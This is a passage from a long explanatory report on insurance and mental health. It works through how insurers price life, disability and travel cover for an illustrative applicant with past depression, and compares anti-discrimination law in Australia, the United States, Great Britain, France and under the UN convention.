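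None of the Australian figures above includes this comparison. Group policies also usually accept members automatically, up to a limit, without asking about their health, so stricter screening of people like Ruth would not have prevented much of the rise in that market.

The industry reports that the rate of mental health TPD claims among people in their 30s rose 732% over ten years. That could be a rise from 1 in 10,000 people to about 8 in 10,000, or from 1 in 1,000 to about 8 in 1,000, and the two would affect premiums very differently.

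### What the mortality data show

Life insurers have better evidence, because researchers have compared the death rates of people with and without mental health conditions. Wang and Hu (2024), in *RGA Study*, used the medical claims of 9.2 million Americans with health insurance. They identified anxiety, depression and bipolar disorder from diagnosis codes in claims from 2012 to 2015, then found 112,218 deaths in 2016 and 2017.

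Wang and Hu use the hazard ratio, which compares the death rate of people with a condition to that of similar people without it. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.5 means a death rate 50% higher. People with mental health conditions tended to have more serious physical illnesses, so Wang and Hu scored everyone's other illnesses from 1 to 10 and adjusted for the score. The ratios for all three conditions fell after the adjustment but stayed significantly above 1. The ratios were higher for more severe illness and for younger people.

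Dela Cruz, in *Patients with bipolar II disorder at risk of dying early*, reports a 2026 Taiwanese study of bipolar II disorder, a serious condition that involves depression and milder highs than bipolar I. The hazard ratio for death among people with the disorder was 1.62 overall, 1.37 for natural causes, and 4.46 for unnatural causes, which include suicide and accidents.

A high risk ratio can add little to an insurer's costs when the baseline risk is low. Suppose depression multiplies a 25-year-old's annual risk of death by 2.5, from 0.5 in 1,000 to 1.25 in 1,000. On a $200,000 policy, that adds $150 a year to expected claims. If it multiplies a 65-year-old's risk by only 1.2, from 10 in 1,000 to 12 in 1,000, it adds $400.

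### What Ruth's life cover should cost

Suppose that someone of Ruth's age with no history of depression has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a year, and that Ruth wants $200,000 of cover. Without her history of depression, the insurer's expected claims would be $200 a year. If that history gives her a hazard ratio of 1.5, they rise to $300. A 50% loading on the part of the premium that pays for claims brings in the extra $100, so the insurer is no worse off for covering her.

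The same calculation works for more serious conditions. At the Taiwanese ratio of 1.62, expected claims would be $324, and an insurer that sets loadings in steps of 25% could charge 75% extra. Even at a ratio of 4, some people would pay the high cost of $800 a year to protect a home.

A higher death rate therefore doesn't explain a refusal on its own. An insurer that isn't sure of the ratio can allow for mistakes by charging a little more across all its loaded policies. If it charges Ruth 50% extra and her true ratio is 1.8, for example, it loses $60 a year on her. Refusal makes more sense where a recent suicide attempt or hospital stay leaves the insurer with little idea of the risk, but even then it could postpone the decision.

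Life insurers in Britain often seem to accept this reasoning. *Mental health working party*, a paper that Balboa, Ballantine and colleagues presented to British actuaries in July 2022, states that most people with a mental health condition get life cover at the standard price.

### Problems with the data

Wang and Hu warn insurers not to convert their hazard ratios directly into premium loadings. One reason is that underwriters judge a condition from clinical details, while the study relied on billing codes. An old billing code for moderate depression could belong to someone who recovered within months or to someone who has relapsed every year since. Wang and Hu therefore conclude only that risk rises with severity, not by how much.

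The people in the study also differ from people who buy life insurance. About 1.2% of the participants died within two years, or roughly six in 1,000 each year, compared with the one in 1,000 assumed for Ruth. Many were presumably older or sicker than a typical applicant.

*Mental Health Underwriting* (Henson and Cochran, 2025), a study for the Society of Actuaries, has a similar limitation. It used public survey and treatment data from 2017 to 2021, not insurers' own records. About 66% of the people with depression had at least one other illness. Patients with private insurance were less likely to die during mental health treatment than those who paid for themselves, while patients on Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, were more likely to. Patients with a substance use disorder were also more likely to die. An average for people with depression therefore partly reflects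 poverty and addiction, and it overstates the risk for an applicant who has neither.

Henson and Cochran recommend that underwriters collect more information about applicants' social circumstances. This might lower Ruth's price, but it would raise the price for poorer applicants, some of whom are poor because they were ill. The information also has to be about the individual. *Quantifying the Effects of Mental Health on U.S. Suicide and Mortality Rates* (Trendler, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) found higher death rates in American counties with more mental distress, especially among young people. That may help an insurer forecast its total claims, but a county's average is a poor guide to any one resident's risk.

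The biggest gap in the data concerns recovery. Wang and Hu counted deaths within a few years of diagnosis, but Ruth's policy lasts 25 years. Balboa and colleagues cite Gilman and others (2017), who found that the link between depression and mortality weakens over time unless the person has another episode. Suppose Ruth's risk is 50% higher for five years and then returns to normal. Ignoring the effect of age, her depression adds $100 a year to expected claims for five years, or $500 in total. With a 50% loading for all 25 years, she pays $2,500 extra. If the insurer knew the pattern, it could cover the extra claims with a 10% loading for the whole policy.

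Insurers can't easily measure the risk from mental health conditions using their own records, because many customers don't disclose their condition. In a YouGov poll of 2,112 British adults for the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *The anxiety of access* (2026), 79% thought disclosing a mental health condition would make cover more expensive, and 65% thought it would reduce their chances of getting it.

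Missing diagnoses can bias risk estimates in either direction. People with mood disorders in Australia wait an average of three years before seeking treatment, according to the University of Sydney's *Australians are waiting 12 years on average before seeking help* (2025). A study based on medical bills counts people with untreated illness as healthy, which raises the death rate of the comparison group and makes depression look less dangerous than it is. But if the people who see a doctor are the more severe cases, the same study overstates the risk of milder depression, and an underwriter can't tell which effect is larger.

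Balboa and colleagues suggest that insurers instead collect data such as age at diagnosis, the number and length of relapses, and whether the customer keeps up with treatment. They expect it to take years to gather enough.

### Why disability cover is harder to price

Unlike a life insurance payout, the cost of an income protection claim depends on how long Ruth is off work.

Suppose Ruth wants cover of $4,000 a month. A standard customer has a 1% chance of claiming in a year and is off work for six months on average, so expected claims are $240 a year. Ruth's history doubles her chance of claiming to 2%. If she would also be off for six months, her expected claims are $480, and a 100% loading covers them. If she would be off for two years, they are $1,920, and the loading would have to be 700%. The insurer needs to know both how likely a claim is and how long it would last, and both are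 uncertain.

Insurers have trouble estimating mental health risk. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Mental health and disability insurance industry review and preview* explains that doctors often give the same patient different diagnoses, even when they use the same manual, and that insurers must rely on patients' own accounts of their symptoms and limitations. People with the same diagnosis also return to work at very different rates. Hines reports that among AIA customers who claimed on income protection for mental health, 71% of those in the company's wellness programme successfully returned to work, against 29% of the others. The programme may have helped, but those who joined may have been more likely to recover anyway.

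TPD cover adds another problem because claims depend on whether someone will ever work again. Depression and bipolar disorder often come and go, so this may be unclear for years. Magill said that a lump sum does not always serve people with these conditions well. The Council of Australian Life Insurers complains that some claimants have to call themselves permanently disabled even when the medical evidence suggests they could return to work.

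This uncertainty gives disability insurers a much better case than life insurers for being cautious about an applicant like Ruth. But they can limit an uncertain cost without removing all cover. If they pay for no more than 12 months on a mental health claim, Ruth's claims in the example would cost at most $960 a year on average. That is still four times the standard cost, but the insurer can set a premium for it.

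### Who pays under each alternative

In Consumer NZ's *Are insurance policy exclusions for mental health unfair?*, the New Zealand insurer MAS said it could respond to the cost of mental health claims by charging people with a history of mental illness more, spreading the cost across all customers, or excluding the illness. These options differ in who pays. The table uses the life insurance example, in which Ruth's extra risk lasts five years, and assumes that a fifth of customers have a similar history.

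| Alternative to refusal | Who pays for the extra risk |
|---|---|
| Permanent 50% loading | Ruth, $2,500 over 25 years |
| 50% loading for five years | Ruth, $500 |
| Review after five years, on request | Ruth, $500 if she has recovered and asks for it; all customers share the cost of running reviews |
| Exclusion for two years | Ruth or her family, if the illness leads to a claim in that time |
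| Same price for everyone | Every customer, about $20 a year while the risk lasts |

A premium surcharge that ends on a fixed date suits depression after a bereavement or divorce, because the extra risk should fade. Balboa and colleagues think it suits long-term conditions less well, since nobody can predict when the risk will fall.

Reviews avoid that guess, but a review that can only lower the price costs the insurer money. Suppose 100 customers pay a 50% loading, which matches their average risk. After five years, 60 have recovered and have normal risk, while the other 40 have 2.25 times the normal risk. The 60 apply for a review and return to the standard price. The 40 keep paying 50% extra but cost 125% extra, so the insurer loses $6,000 a year. It could set a higher loading at the start, so that the 100 cover the loss themselves, or spread the loss across all its customers. With 10,000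 customers, that would be 60 cents each a year, before administrative costs.

For income protection, a time-limited exclusion is much better than a refusal, because the customer is immediately covered for everything else, usually at the normal price. But the insurer may not end the exclusion on time. Consumer NZ describes a medical worker who had counselling about workplace bullying and her separation from her husband, but had never had a mental health diagnosis. When she bought income protection in 2017, MAS excluded mental health claims for two years. At the first review it kept the exclusion, because she had taken time off work and her doctor had noted depressive symptoms. The exclusion ended only in February 2022, after she showed that her mental health had been well managed for two years. If it had ended automatically unless MAS could point to a new episode, the burden of proof would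 have been on MAS.

During an exclusion, the cost of a relapse falls on the customer's savings and family, and then on the state. In Australia, about 286,000 recipients of the Disability Support Pension, or 37%, have a psychological or psychiatric condition as their main condition.

Pooling, which means charging everyone the same price, adds little to what healthier customers pay for life cover in this example. If 800 customers cost $200 a year and 200 cost $300, the average is $220. Some of the 800 might leave for a rival that charges them $200, but many wouldn't go through another application to save $20 a year. For income protection, the effect depends on how long claims last, which is uncertain. With 800 customers who cost $240 a year and 200 like Ruth, the price for everyone would be $288 if her claims last six months and $576 if they last two years. At $576, the healthier customers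 would have good reason to leave.

Australia's retirement funds already pool much of this cost in their group policies, and members pay for it through their premiums. AustralianSuper, a large fund, raised the price of its TPD cover by an average of 40% from 30 May 2026, according to Hines. After meeting the heads of the country's life insurers in April, the regulators APRA and ASIC (2026) reported that funds often respond to rising claims by raising premiums and cutting cover instead of redesigning the product.

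Redesigning cover would probably help people with mental health conditions more than any change in price. AIA is moving towards TPD cover for severe and permanent loss of the ability to work, and income protection as the main cover for conditions from which people may recover. This would suit someone like Ruth if she could get income protection, but insurers refuse applicants with depression more often for that product than for TPD. Take-up of new TPD designs is also low among customers who buy through advisers, and Magill said in May 2026 that the industry had not agreed on what a sustainable product should look like.

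### Whether higher prices deter people from getting help

If insurers charge people more for having had treatment, some may avoid it. Australia's National Mental Health Commission raised this concern about early treatment in its *Submission to the Royal Commission*, and Consumer NZ makes the same argument.

The incentive exists. Consumer NZ had people pose as customers and call insurers. Two sellers said they would offer income protection to a woman who had been to six counselling sessions but had no diagnosis. Another caller had seen her doctor about anxiety during the first Covid lockdown and taken medication for it, and an adviser told her that an exclusion was likely. The insurer, AIA, later said that the adviser was wrong and that it would assess a full application. The self-employed applicant quoted by D'Arcy in the last section faced a more direct incentive, since the insurer would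 offer no cover until they stopped taking their medication.

Insurers' costs could also rise if people avoid treatment. The University of Hong Kong reports that antidepressants lowered the risk of death among people with depression by about 20%, though people who take them may differ in other ways from those who don't. If untreated depression multiplied someone's risk by 1.8, treatment that cut the risk by 20% would bring the multiple down to 1.44. The treated applicant would have a diagnosis to disclose and pay a 50% loading, while an undiagnosed, untreated applicant would pay the standard price despite the higher risk.

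No study seems to have measured how many people act on this incentive and avoid treatment because of insurance. The British poll shows that people expect disclosing a condition to count against them, but someone can see a doctor and still hide the condition from an insurer. The Australian figures show that people delay treatment, but not that insurance is the reason.

People who already have a life policy have no reason to avoid treatment to protect it. The Australian Medical Association's *Mental illness and life insurance* explains that an insurer can't raise the premium or cancel the policy because a customer's health later changes, as long as the customer answered the original questions truthfully. Any deterrent effect should therefore be strongest among people who expect to apply soon, such as couples saving for a home. Researchers could test for this by checking whether fewer people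 see a doctor about depression in the months before they take out a mortgage and more do in the months after.

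## What the law allows life, disability and travel insurers to do

Most disability discrimination laws cover insurance but make an exception for decisions based on reasonable evidence of risk. Ruth's 50% loading would otherwise be disparate treatment, because the insurer charges her more because of her depression, but the exception allows the loading if the insurer's evidence is good enough. Countries differ on how good the evidence must be and on whether the insurer must also consider the individual applicant, so an insurer with weak data isn't necessarily breaking the law.

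Australia has the most complete record on both questions, because campaigners there have challenged insurers over mental health for more than a decade. American insurers have won most of the cases against them, and few British cases seem to have reached a higher court.

### Australia's exception for insurers

The Public Interest Advocacy Centre's *Mental Health Discrimination in Insurance* (2021) explains that Australian discrimination laws generally define disability to include any disorder that affects a person's emotions or judgment, including one they had in the past, may have in the future or only appear to have. The federal Disability Discrimination Act 1992 doesn't require a disability to last at least 12 months, so Ruth would qualify more easily than in Britain.

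Section 46 of the Act contains the exception for insurers. The *Supplementary Submission to the Life Code Review* (2026), by the Financial Rights Legal Centre and other consumer advocates, explains how it works. The insurer must first look for actuarial or statistical data. If it has such data, or could reasonably get them, it may treat the applicant worse only if its decision is based on the data, it is reasonable to rely on them, and the decision is reasonable given the data and any "other relevant factors". If there are no data and the insurer can't reasonably get any, it may rely on other relevant factors alone. It can't do so just because its data are unhelpful.

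These other factors include anything that makes the applicant a lower risk than average, such as a good medical report, or a higher one. In its guidelines, the Australian Human Rights Commission emphasises the individual's circumstances and tells insurers not to refuse people automatically for disclosing a mental health condition.

Suppose Ruth applied for income protection in Australia and the insurer excluded all mental health claims. The insurer could probably show that people with past depression claim more often. A court would then consider whether the data apply to people like her, and whether the insurer took account of her single episode and successful treatment. The breadth of the exclusion also matters, because evidence that might justify excluding depression gives much less support for excluding PTSD after a car crash.

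The leading case on section 46, *QBE Travel Insurance v Bassanelli* (2004), concerns cancer. QBE refused to sell a woman with advanced breast cancer any travel insurance, even a policy that excluded her cancer. The Federal Court ruled against QBE, and Justice Mansfield found its decision-making too formulaic, or inclined to stereotype her by her disability. The self-employed British applicant who offered to go without mental health cover, and still couldn't buy income protection, would have had a good case under this ruling.

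Insurers have other duties after they sell a policy. The Justice and Equity Centre's *Tackling mental health discrimination in insurance* describes a woman who bought income protection from TAL. When she applied, she truthfully answered that she had never had advice or treatment for a mental health condition. She later claimed for cancer. TAL found in her medical records that she had seen a psychologist after a relationship ended, and cancelled the policy, although the psychologist confirmed that she had never had a diagnosis. The Federal Court found that TAL had breached its duty of utmost good faith in handling the claim.

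### Exclusions in standard travel policies

QBE at least received an application from the woman with cancer, whereas an insurer that writes an exclusion into its standard policy doesn't assess anyone.

Ella Ingram, a school student in Victoria, had no mental illness when she bought a QBE travel policy for a school trip to New York. She then developed depression and had to cancel. QBE refused her claim because the policy excluded mental illness. In *Ingram v QBE* (2015), a state tribunal ruled that QBE had discriminated twice, by putting the exclusion in the policy and by using it to refuse her claim. The tribunal awarded her about A$4,300 for the trip and A$15,000 for the distress.

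QBE could not show that it had based the exclusion on adequate data. It also argued unjustifiable hardship, a separate defence under the Act for cases where avoiding discrimination would cost too much. The tribunal accepted that a cost large enough to threaten an insurer's survival would probably qualify as unjustifiable hardship, but a minor one would not. The insurer has to prove the hardship, and QBE did not produce enough reliable evidence that removing the exclusion would reduce its profits.

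The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere in Australia but, according to the Justice and Equity Centre, several of the largest insurers removed blanket mental health exclusions from travel insurance in 2017. The Victorian Equal Opportunity and Human Rights Commission then investigated the market. Its report, *Fair-minded Cover* (2019), found that the insurers it examined had sold more than 365,000 policies with discriminatory terms, without adequate data to justify excluding every mental health condition. In 2020, a new code for general insurers, which sell travel cover, moved away from blanket exclusions.

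The Public Interest Advocacy Centre (now the Justice and Equity Centre) ran much of the campaign. Between 2012 and 2021 it helped about 180 clients with insurance decisions connected to their mental health. In a 2021 report, it acknowledged progress on travel insurance but found that life insurers still often refused applicants because of their mental health, or excluded all mental health claims, without clear evidence. It recommended that insurers show applicants the data behind a decision on request, and that they cover people wherever possible, using prices, caps and limited exclusions to manage the risk.

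### The life insurers' own code

Australian life insurers also follow the Life Insurance Code of Practice, a set of promises written by the industry. The first version, in force from July 2017, committed them to following discrimination law and basing decisions on evidence. The next version, in force from July 2023, dropped that explicit commitment. It added clause 2.1(b), a promise not to put a blanket mental health exclusion in the standard terms of new products. The 2021 report had recommended such a promise.

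Clause 2.1(b) doesn't apply to group policies or to products that cover specific conditions, according to Riskinfo's *Independent Review Calls for 85 Life Code Reforms* (2026). The clause also applies only to standard terms, so an insurer can sell a policy that includes mental health cover and then exclude that cover for each applicant who discloses depression.

The Life Code Compliance Committee's 2025 review, described earlier, found this kind of practice, with exclusions and refusals that hardly depended on what applicants disclosed. An insurer that works that way will have trouble meeting section 46, because it asks about an applicant's circumstances and then ignores them. The committee did not rule on whether any insurer had broken the Act. It said it would ask insurers for updates on training, underwriting and data, and would consider further action against those that failed to fix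 the problems. It can also impose sanctions and financial penalties, according to the Council of Australian Life Insurers' page *Stronger protections for Australians*.

### The insurers' case for changing the code

Peter Kell, a former deputy chair of the financial regulator ASIC, reviewed the code in 2025 and 2026. In his interim report of 10 April 2026, he interpreted clause 2.1(b) as stricter than the Act, according to *Interim Report of the Life Insurance Code of Practice Review* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mallesons. On that reading, an insurer with excellent data might lawfully sell a policy with a blanket exclusion and still break the code.

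In its submission *Life Code independent review* (2026), the insurers' body CALI asked Kell to let standard policies limit mental health cover without assessing each customer, for example through higher premiums, caps, payment by instalments or waiting periods. Some insurers already sold policies that excluded mental health only above a certain sum, but the compliance committee had raised concerns that this was a blanket exclusion.

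The submission relied mainly on cost. Insurers paid A$2.42 billion for mental health claims in 2024, somewhat more than the figure CALI has given elsewhere. These made up 26.5% of all claims but 34% of the amount paid, so the average mental health claim cost over 40% more than the average for other claims. CALI added that more generous cover makes people more likely to claim for mental ill health, and that a large lump sum can give people a reason to prove they will never recover.

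The figures support redesigning disability cover more than changing the code. Of the A$2.42 billion, A$1.68 billion went to claims on group policies, which clause 2.1(b) doesn't cover. Even if Kell had removed the clause completely, the change would have directly affected only the kind of policies that produced about 30% of the cost. CALI would reply that the problem is growing in both markets, so insurers need to act in both.

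Clyde & Co, a law firm that works with life insurers, argued in its *Life Code Review Interim Report* (2026) that standard terms don't discriminate against anyone because they apply to every customer. It said insurers could sell cover that includes mental health and cheaper cover that excludes it, and people could choose before they became ill.

*Ingram* is a difficult precedent for this argument. The tribunal found discrimination even though Ella Ingram was well when she bought her policy and QBE gave everyone the same terms. But an insurer could try to distinguish her case because she had no choice between levels of cover.

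The choice might not last, because of adverse selection. As healthier customers moved to the cheaper policy, the price of the other policy would rise until few people bought it unless they expected to claim.

### The consumer centres' objection

The consumer legal centres made a more radical argument. They said clause 2.1(b) clarifies the Act without adding to it, because section 46 always requires the insurer to consider other relevant factors, most prominently the individual. A standard exclusion takes no account of any individual, so they concluded that it can't meet the test, however good the data. In their view, an insurer can't avoid this by choosing not to ask about a person's circumstances. They also warned that removing the clause would probably lead to more litigation.

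This works well against the practices the compliance committee found, where an insurer has an applicant's medical history and disregards it, but less well against a policy sold without health questions. Taken literally, it would require an insurer to assess everyone before limiting cover, and people like Ruth lose out when they are assessed individually. They would be better off with a policy that accepted everyone and paid mental health claims for up to 12 months than with a refusal.

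Insurers could also cap mental health claims for everyone and keep their questionnaires. They could then still refuse Ruth, and customers without her history would lose cover too. In its submission, CALI did not offer to drop individual underwriting in exchange for the caps.

### Kell's final report and the industry's response

Kell published his final report, with 85 recommendations, on 30 June 2026. He called the treatment of mental health exclusions the most contested issue and obtained legal advice on it from the barrister Stephen Walsh. *Life insurers allowed to limit, not drop, mental health cover* (Libatique, 2026) reports that he recommended the code ban standard policies that exclude mental health completely, even where the Act would allow them. The ban would also cover policies that let customers opt out of mental health cover, which rules out the choice that Clyde & Co proposed.

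Standard policies could still limit mental health cover if the limit complied with the Act and the rest of the code, and if the insurer documented actuarial or statistical support for it and reviewed it at least every three years. Insurers would also have to follow guidance that doesn't exist yet. Kell told CALI to lead its development with the Australian Human Rights Commission, consumer groups and mental health organisations.

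Walsh advised that an insurer can lawfully exclude or limit cover if it meets the Act's tests for data or hardship, but that excluding every mental health condition would be harder to defend than a narrower exclusion. Kell used the advice to shape his recommendations but did not claim that it settled the law, so the consumer centres' argument remains open for a court to decide.

The hardest part of the guidance will be defining when a limit becomes an exclusion. Suppose a total and permanent disability (TPD) policy pays A$500,000, a customer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of claiming in any given year, and a third of claims are for mental health.

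| Mental health cover | Expected claims per customer, per year | Saving for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Full A$500,000 | A$500 | None |
| Capped at A$200,000 | A$400 | A$100 |
| Capped at A$10,000 | About A$337 | About A$163 |
| Excluded | About A$333 | About A$167 |

A ban on complete exclusions alone would allow a cap of A$200,000, which leaves the customer with useful cover. It would also allow a cap of A$10,000, which saves the insurer almost as much as an exclusion and which someone who could never work again would spend within months. According to CALI's submission, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, the industry's ombudsman, had wanted the code to make clear that a blanket exclusion need not be total.

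According to Riskinfo, Kell also recommended that applicants whom insurers assess individually get written reasons, a chance to correct information, and, on request, a plain English summary of the data behind the decision. The summary would help most with section 46, since applicants currently have little idea whether the insurer has any data. The consumer centres had asked insurers to review their underwriting evidence every year.

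Customers still cannot enforce the code through their contracts. Mallesons reported that Kell's interim report favoured writing the code into new customers' contracts, which would let them sue over a breach. Wood (2026) reports in *Life insurance code review parks enforceability question* that Kell supported the idea in his final report but left it until the next review. Kell also recommended a review every five years, so the next one could be in 2031.

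The Financial Rights Legal Centre supported most of the recommendations and called the report a sensible roadmap. CALI also welcomed the report and published an action plan on 30 September 2026. The plan commits insurers to changes on mental health cover and claims handling, but leaves important product questions until mid-2027 (Libatique, 2026, *Life insurers commit to Code changes while deferring hardest questions*). In late November, the industry was still drafting the new code (Bolivar, 2026, *Zurich's Justin Delaney elected CALI chair, replacing AIA's Damien Mu*). Until it takes effect, clause 2.1(b) remains the rule for new individual policies. The Act could also change, because the Australian government is reviewing it (Attorney-General's Department, *Review of the Disability Discrimination Act*).

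### The insurance safe harbor in American law

The ADA restricts insurers much less. Section 501(c), known as the safe harbor, lets them underwrite, classify and administer risks in any way consistent with state law, provided they don't use this freedom as a "subterfuge" to evade the Act's purposes. Employers' benefit plans have a similar freedom. The section doesn't mention actuarial data, so in practice an applicant's protection depends mostly on the state where she lives.

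Many US states follow a model regulation from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. It bars insurers from refusing people, limiting their cover or charging them more solely because of a physical or mental impairment, unless the insurer relies on sound actuarial principles or on "actual or reasonably anticipated experience". The last phrase gives insurers a lot of discretion, because an underwriter with no figures could say that she reasonably expects people with recent depression to claim more. An Australian insurer could make that argument only if it could not reasonably get data, and it would still have to consider the individual.

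The appeals courts disagree about whether the ADA covers the terms of an insurance policy. Title III, which applies to businesses open to the public, lists an "insurance office" among the places it covers. Some courts read this to mean that a disabled customer must be able to enter the office and buy what everyone else can buy, but that the insurer may decide what it sells.

The federal appeals court in New York took a broader view in *Pallozzi v. Allstate* (1999). Allstate had refused joint life insurance to a married couple who both had mental disabilities. The court held that Title III covers an insurer's decision to refuse someone, and that the safe harbor protects the insurer only if it followed state law. New York law requires such a refusal to have a sound actuarial basis or be based on reasonably anticipated experience, and Allstate had not yet shown either. Ruth would have a better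 chance with a federal claim in New York than in Ohio, where the appeals court takes the narrower view.

### Why American insurers can cap benefits for mental illness

Most American lawsuits over insurance and mental health have concerned long-term disability benefits, not refusals to insure. Many employers provide a policy that pays until age 65 for a physical disability but for only 24 months for a mental illness. For a 35-year-old entitled to $4,000 a month, the 24-month limit reduces the maximum payout from $1.44 million to $96,000.

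Ouida Parker had this kind of policy through her employer. It stopped paying for her severe depression after 24 months, and she sued the employer and the insurer, MetLife. In *Parker v. Metropolitan Life* (1997), the full federal appeals court in Cincinnati ruled against her. By 2000, at least seven regional federal appeals courts had rejected challenges to such differences in benefits.

Insurers and employers won for three main reasons. First, most of these courts held that the ADA forbids treating disabled people worse than others but doesn't require equal benefits for different disabilities. Every employee received the same policy and cap, so nobody had worse terms than a colleague. Second, some courts, including the one in Cincinnati, held that Title III doesn't cover what a policy contains. Third, where the safe harbor came up, courts often declined to make insurers justify the cap with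 data. Several read "subterfuge" as requiring intent to evade the Act, which is hard to prove against a clause that was common before the Act.

In 2001, by contrast, a panel of judges in Atlanta held in *Johnson v. K Mart* that a benefit cap applying only to mental disabilities was discrimination. The full court cancelled that ruling when it agreed to rehear the case, and the employer's bankruptcy then halted the proceedings.

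The first reason, which Clyde & Co also gives, is that terms which apply to everyone don't discriminate. American courts accepted this argument, but the Australian tribunal in *Ingram* did not. The argument is too broad, since a policy that paid nothing for mental illness would also treat every employee the same. Insurers argue more convincingly that mental health claims are hard to verify and can last for decades, so without a cap an employer might buy less cover for everybody. Courts could test that claim by requiring evidence, but under the safe harbor most haven't had to. Parity, the rule that health plans may not limit mental health care more strictly than comparable medical care, doesn't apply to these disability benefits.

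### Colorado's law on insurers' data

Colorado has the most ambitious state law on insurers' use of data and algorithms. *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (Colorado Revised Statutes, 2021), passed as SB 21-169, forbids unfair discrimination on several grounds, including disability. It covers external data such as credit scores, social media habits and court records, and any model that uses such data.

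Using such data is unfair if the data correlate with a protected characteristic and produce a disproportionately negative outcome beyond what is reasonably related to the insurer's costs. For example, if a credit-based model leads an insurer to charge people with past depression 40% more when their expected claims are 25% higher, a 25% increase would probably be lawful, but the other 15 percentage points might not be.

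Insurers must explain to the state's insurance commissioner what external data they use, run a process to detect unfair discrimination, and have a senior officer vouch for that process. The commissioner had to write rules on how insurers can show that they have tested their models.

Colorado's law lists disability, but the tests so far do not cover it. The first rule under the law, which required life insurers to set up governance and risk management from November 2023, concerned race. In September 2023 the state published a draft testing rule for life insurers that covered only race and ethnicity. Insurers would have estimated each applicant's race from name and address, then compared approval rates and prices between groups. No final version seems to have followed, and depression cannot be estimated from a name and address in a comparable way. The law doesn't require insurers to collect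 disability information either, which leaves a gap similar to the one in hiring audits.

The law also lets life and disability insurers keep using an individual's medical information if it is directly related to the risk under sound actuarial principles. They don't have to test it unless they put it into a model that also uses external data. If the software described earlier scored Ruth on her prescriptions alone, the score might fall outside the testing duty, depending on how Colorado classifies pharmacy records. If the score combined prescriptions with credit data, the insurer would have to include both in any test.

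Applicants won't see the results because the documents insurers give the commissioner are confidential. Nobody can use those documents as evidence in a private lawsuit either.

### Great Britain's test of reasonableness

In Great Britain, Schedule 3 of the Equality Act 2010 allows an insurer to treat a disabled person differently if the treatment is reasonable and based on information that is relevant to the risk and comes from a source on which it is reasonable to rely.

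The information a British insurer relies on doesn't have to be statistical. It could be a table of death rates or a report from Ruth's doctor. This gives British insurers more freedom than Australian ones, who can't ignore data they could reasonably obtain. But under both laws, an insurer with a reliable study on depression still has to show that its decision about the applicant is reasonable, and a refusal is harder to defend when a loading would have covered the extra cost.

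Ruth's life insurer would probably succeed in defending its loading. It has research that links depression to higher death rates and a report on her own health, and the loading is moderate. She could argue that charging it for 25 years is unreasonable if the risk fades within five, but the insurer would answer that nobody has measured the decline precisely. She would first have to show that her depression counts as a disability, and in Britain that could be the harder part.

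The travel insurers that Lees and colleagues tested are in a weaker position. Most refused the invented customer with severe bipolar disorder, and among the rest the highest quote was more than four times the lowest. Prices normally vary because insurers have different costs and may want different customers, but a gap this wide suggests that at least some of them were guessing. A customer could reasonably ask what information supports her price, and the insurer would have to produce it if she sued.

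The Act has no separate rule for blanket exclusions, so an insurer that excluded mental health from every travel policy would have to justify this under the same test. Information about severe illness would hardly support excluding a claim for a first episode of anxiety. There seems to be no prominent British ruling like *Ingram*, so insurers and customers have little guidance beyond the wording of the Act.

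### The UN convention and the rest of Europe

Article 25(e) of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires countries to prohibit discrimination against disabled people in health insurance, and in life insurance where national law permits such insurance. Insurers must provide both "in a fair and reasonable manner". Australia, the UK and the EU have all joined the convention. The United States signed it in 2009 but has never ratified it.

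The article leaves most of the dispute unresolved. "Fair and reasonable" could describe either a loading that matches the risk or one price for everyone. The article doesn't name travel or disability insurance, although the convention's general ban on disability discrimination applies to them. An applicant would mainly use the article indirectly, to argue that a national exception should be read narrowly. Ruth could not sue an insurer under the convention itself in an Australian or British court.

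The EU has no general law against disability discrimination in private insurance, so the rules depend mostly on the member state. The exception is the AI Act, which imposes duties on life and health insurers that use high-risk software. France has gone furthest to protect mortgage borrowers with a history of depression. Since 2022, insurers there may not ask health questions about cover for a mortgage if the insured share is €200,000 or less and the borrower will finish repaying before turning 60. Insurers spread the cost across all borrowers. Because they can't ask about depression, they can't charge more for it, exclude it or refuse someone over it, and there is no need to argue over data.

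### What insurers may do in each country

The table gives the position in December 2026 for policies that people buy for themselves. It leaves out health insurance.

| | May the insurer ask about mental health? | May it refuse? | May it use a blanket exclusion? | What evidence must it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, life and disability | Yes | Yes, if it meets section 46, but not automatically | Not in the standard terms of new policies, under the code; Kell would allow limits | Data on which it is reasonable to rely, if obtainable, and the applicant's own circumstances |
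| Australia, travel | Yes | Same test | Only if it can prove adequate data or unjustifiable hardship, which QBE could not | Same |
| United States, most states | Yes | Yes, within state law | Usually yes; 24-month caps on disability benefits are common | Often sound actuarial principles or reasonably anticipated experience; under the ADA, most courts haven't required data |
| Colorado | Yes | As in other states | As in other states | The same, plus a process for detecting unfair discrimination in external data; tests so far concern race |
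| Great Britain | Yes | Yes, if reasonable | Only if it meets the same test | Relevant information from a reliable source, which need not be statistical |
| France, mortgages within the 2022 limits | No | Not on health grounds | Not on the basis of a borrower's health | None, because it may not assess health |

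## Unequal health insurance cover for mental health care

Because the Affordable Care Act stops standard American health plans from turning Ruth away or charging her more over her depression, any exclusion from health cover happens later, when she looks for a therapist and the plan limits what it will pay for. (Short-term health plans fall outside these rules and can still turn her down.)

Insurers still have a reason to deter customers who need a lot of care. Ron Howrigon, a consultant who used to manage insurers' contracts with doctors and therapists, told the non-profit newsroom ProPublica that one way to avoid people with chronic mental illness "is to not have a great network". A plan's network is the group of clinicians who have agreed a price with it. In some markets, the Affordable Care Act moves money from insurers with healthier customers to those with sicker ones, which weakens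 this incentive but doesn't remove it.

### Co-payments and visit caps

The main protection is the Mental Health Parity and Addiction Equity Act of 2008, which requires a plan's limits on mental health and addiction treatment to be no stricter than its limits on medical care. The act applies to most employer plans, plans that people buy themselves, and Medicaid plans run by private insurers. It doesn't apply to Medicare, the public programme for older people. It also doesn't require large employers to cover mental health care, although most do.

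To check a plan, an analyst sorts its benefits into six classes: inpatient and outpatient care, each in and out of network, plus emergency care and prescription drugs. The analyst compares benefits only within a class, so a therapy session is never compared with a hospital stay. A plan may also separate office visits from other outpatient care.

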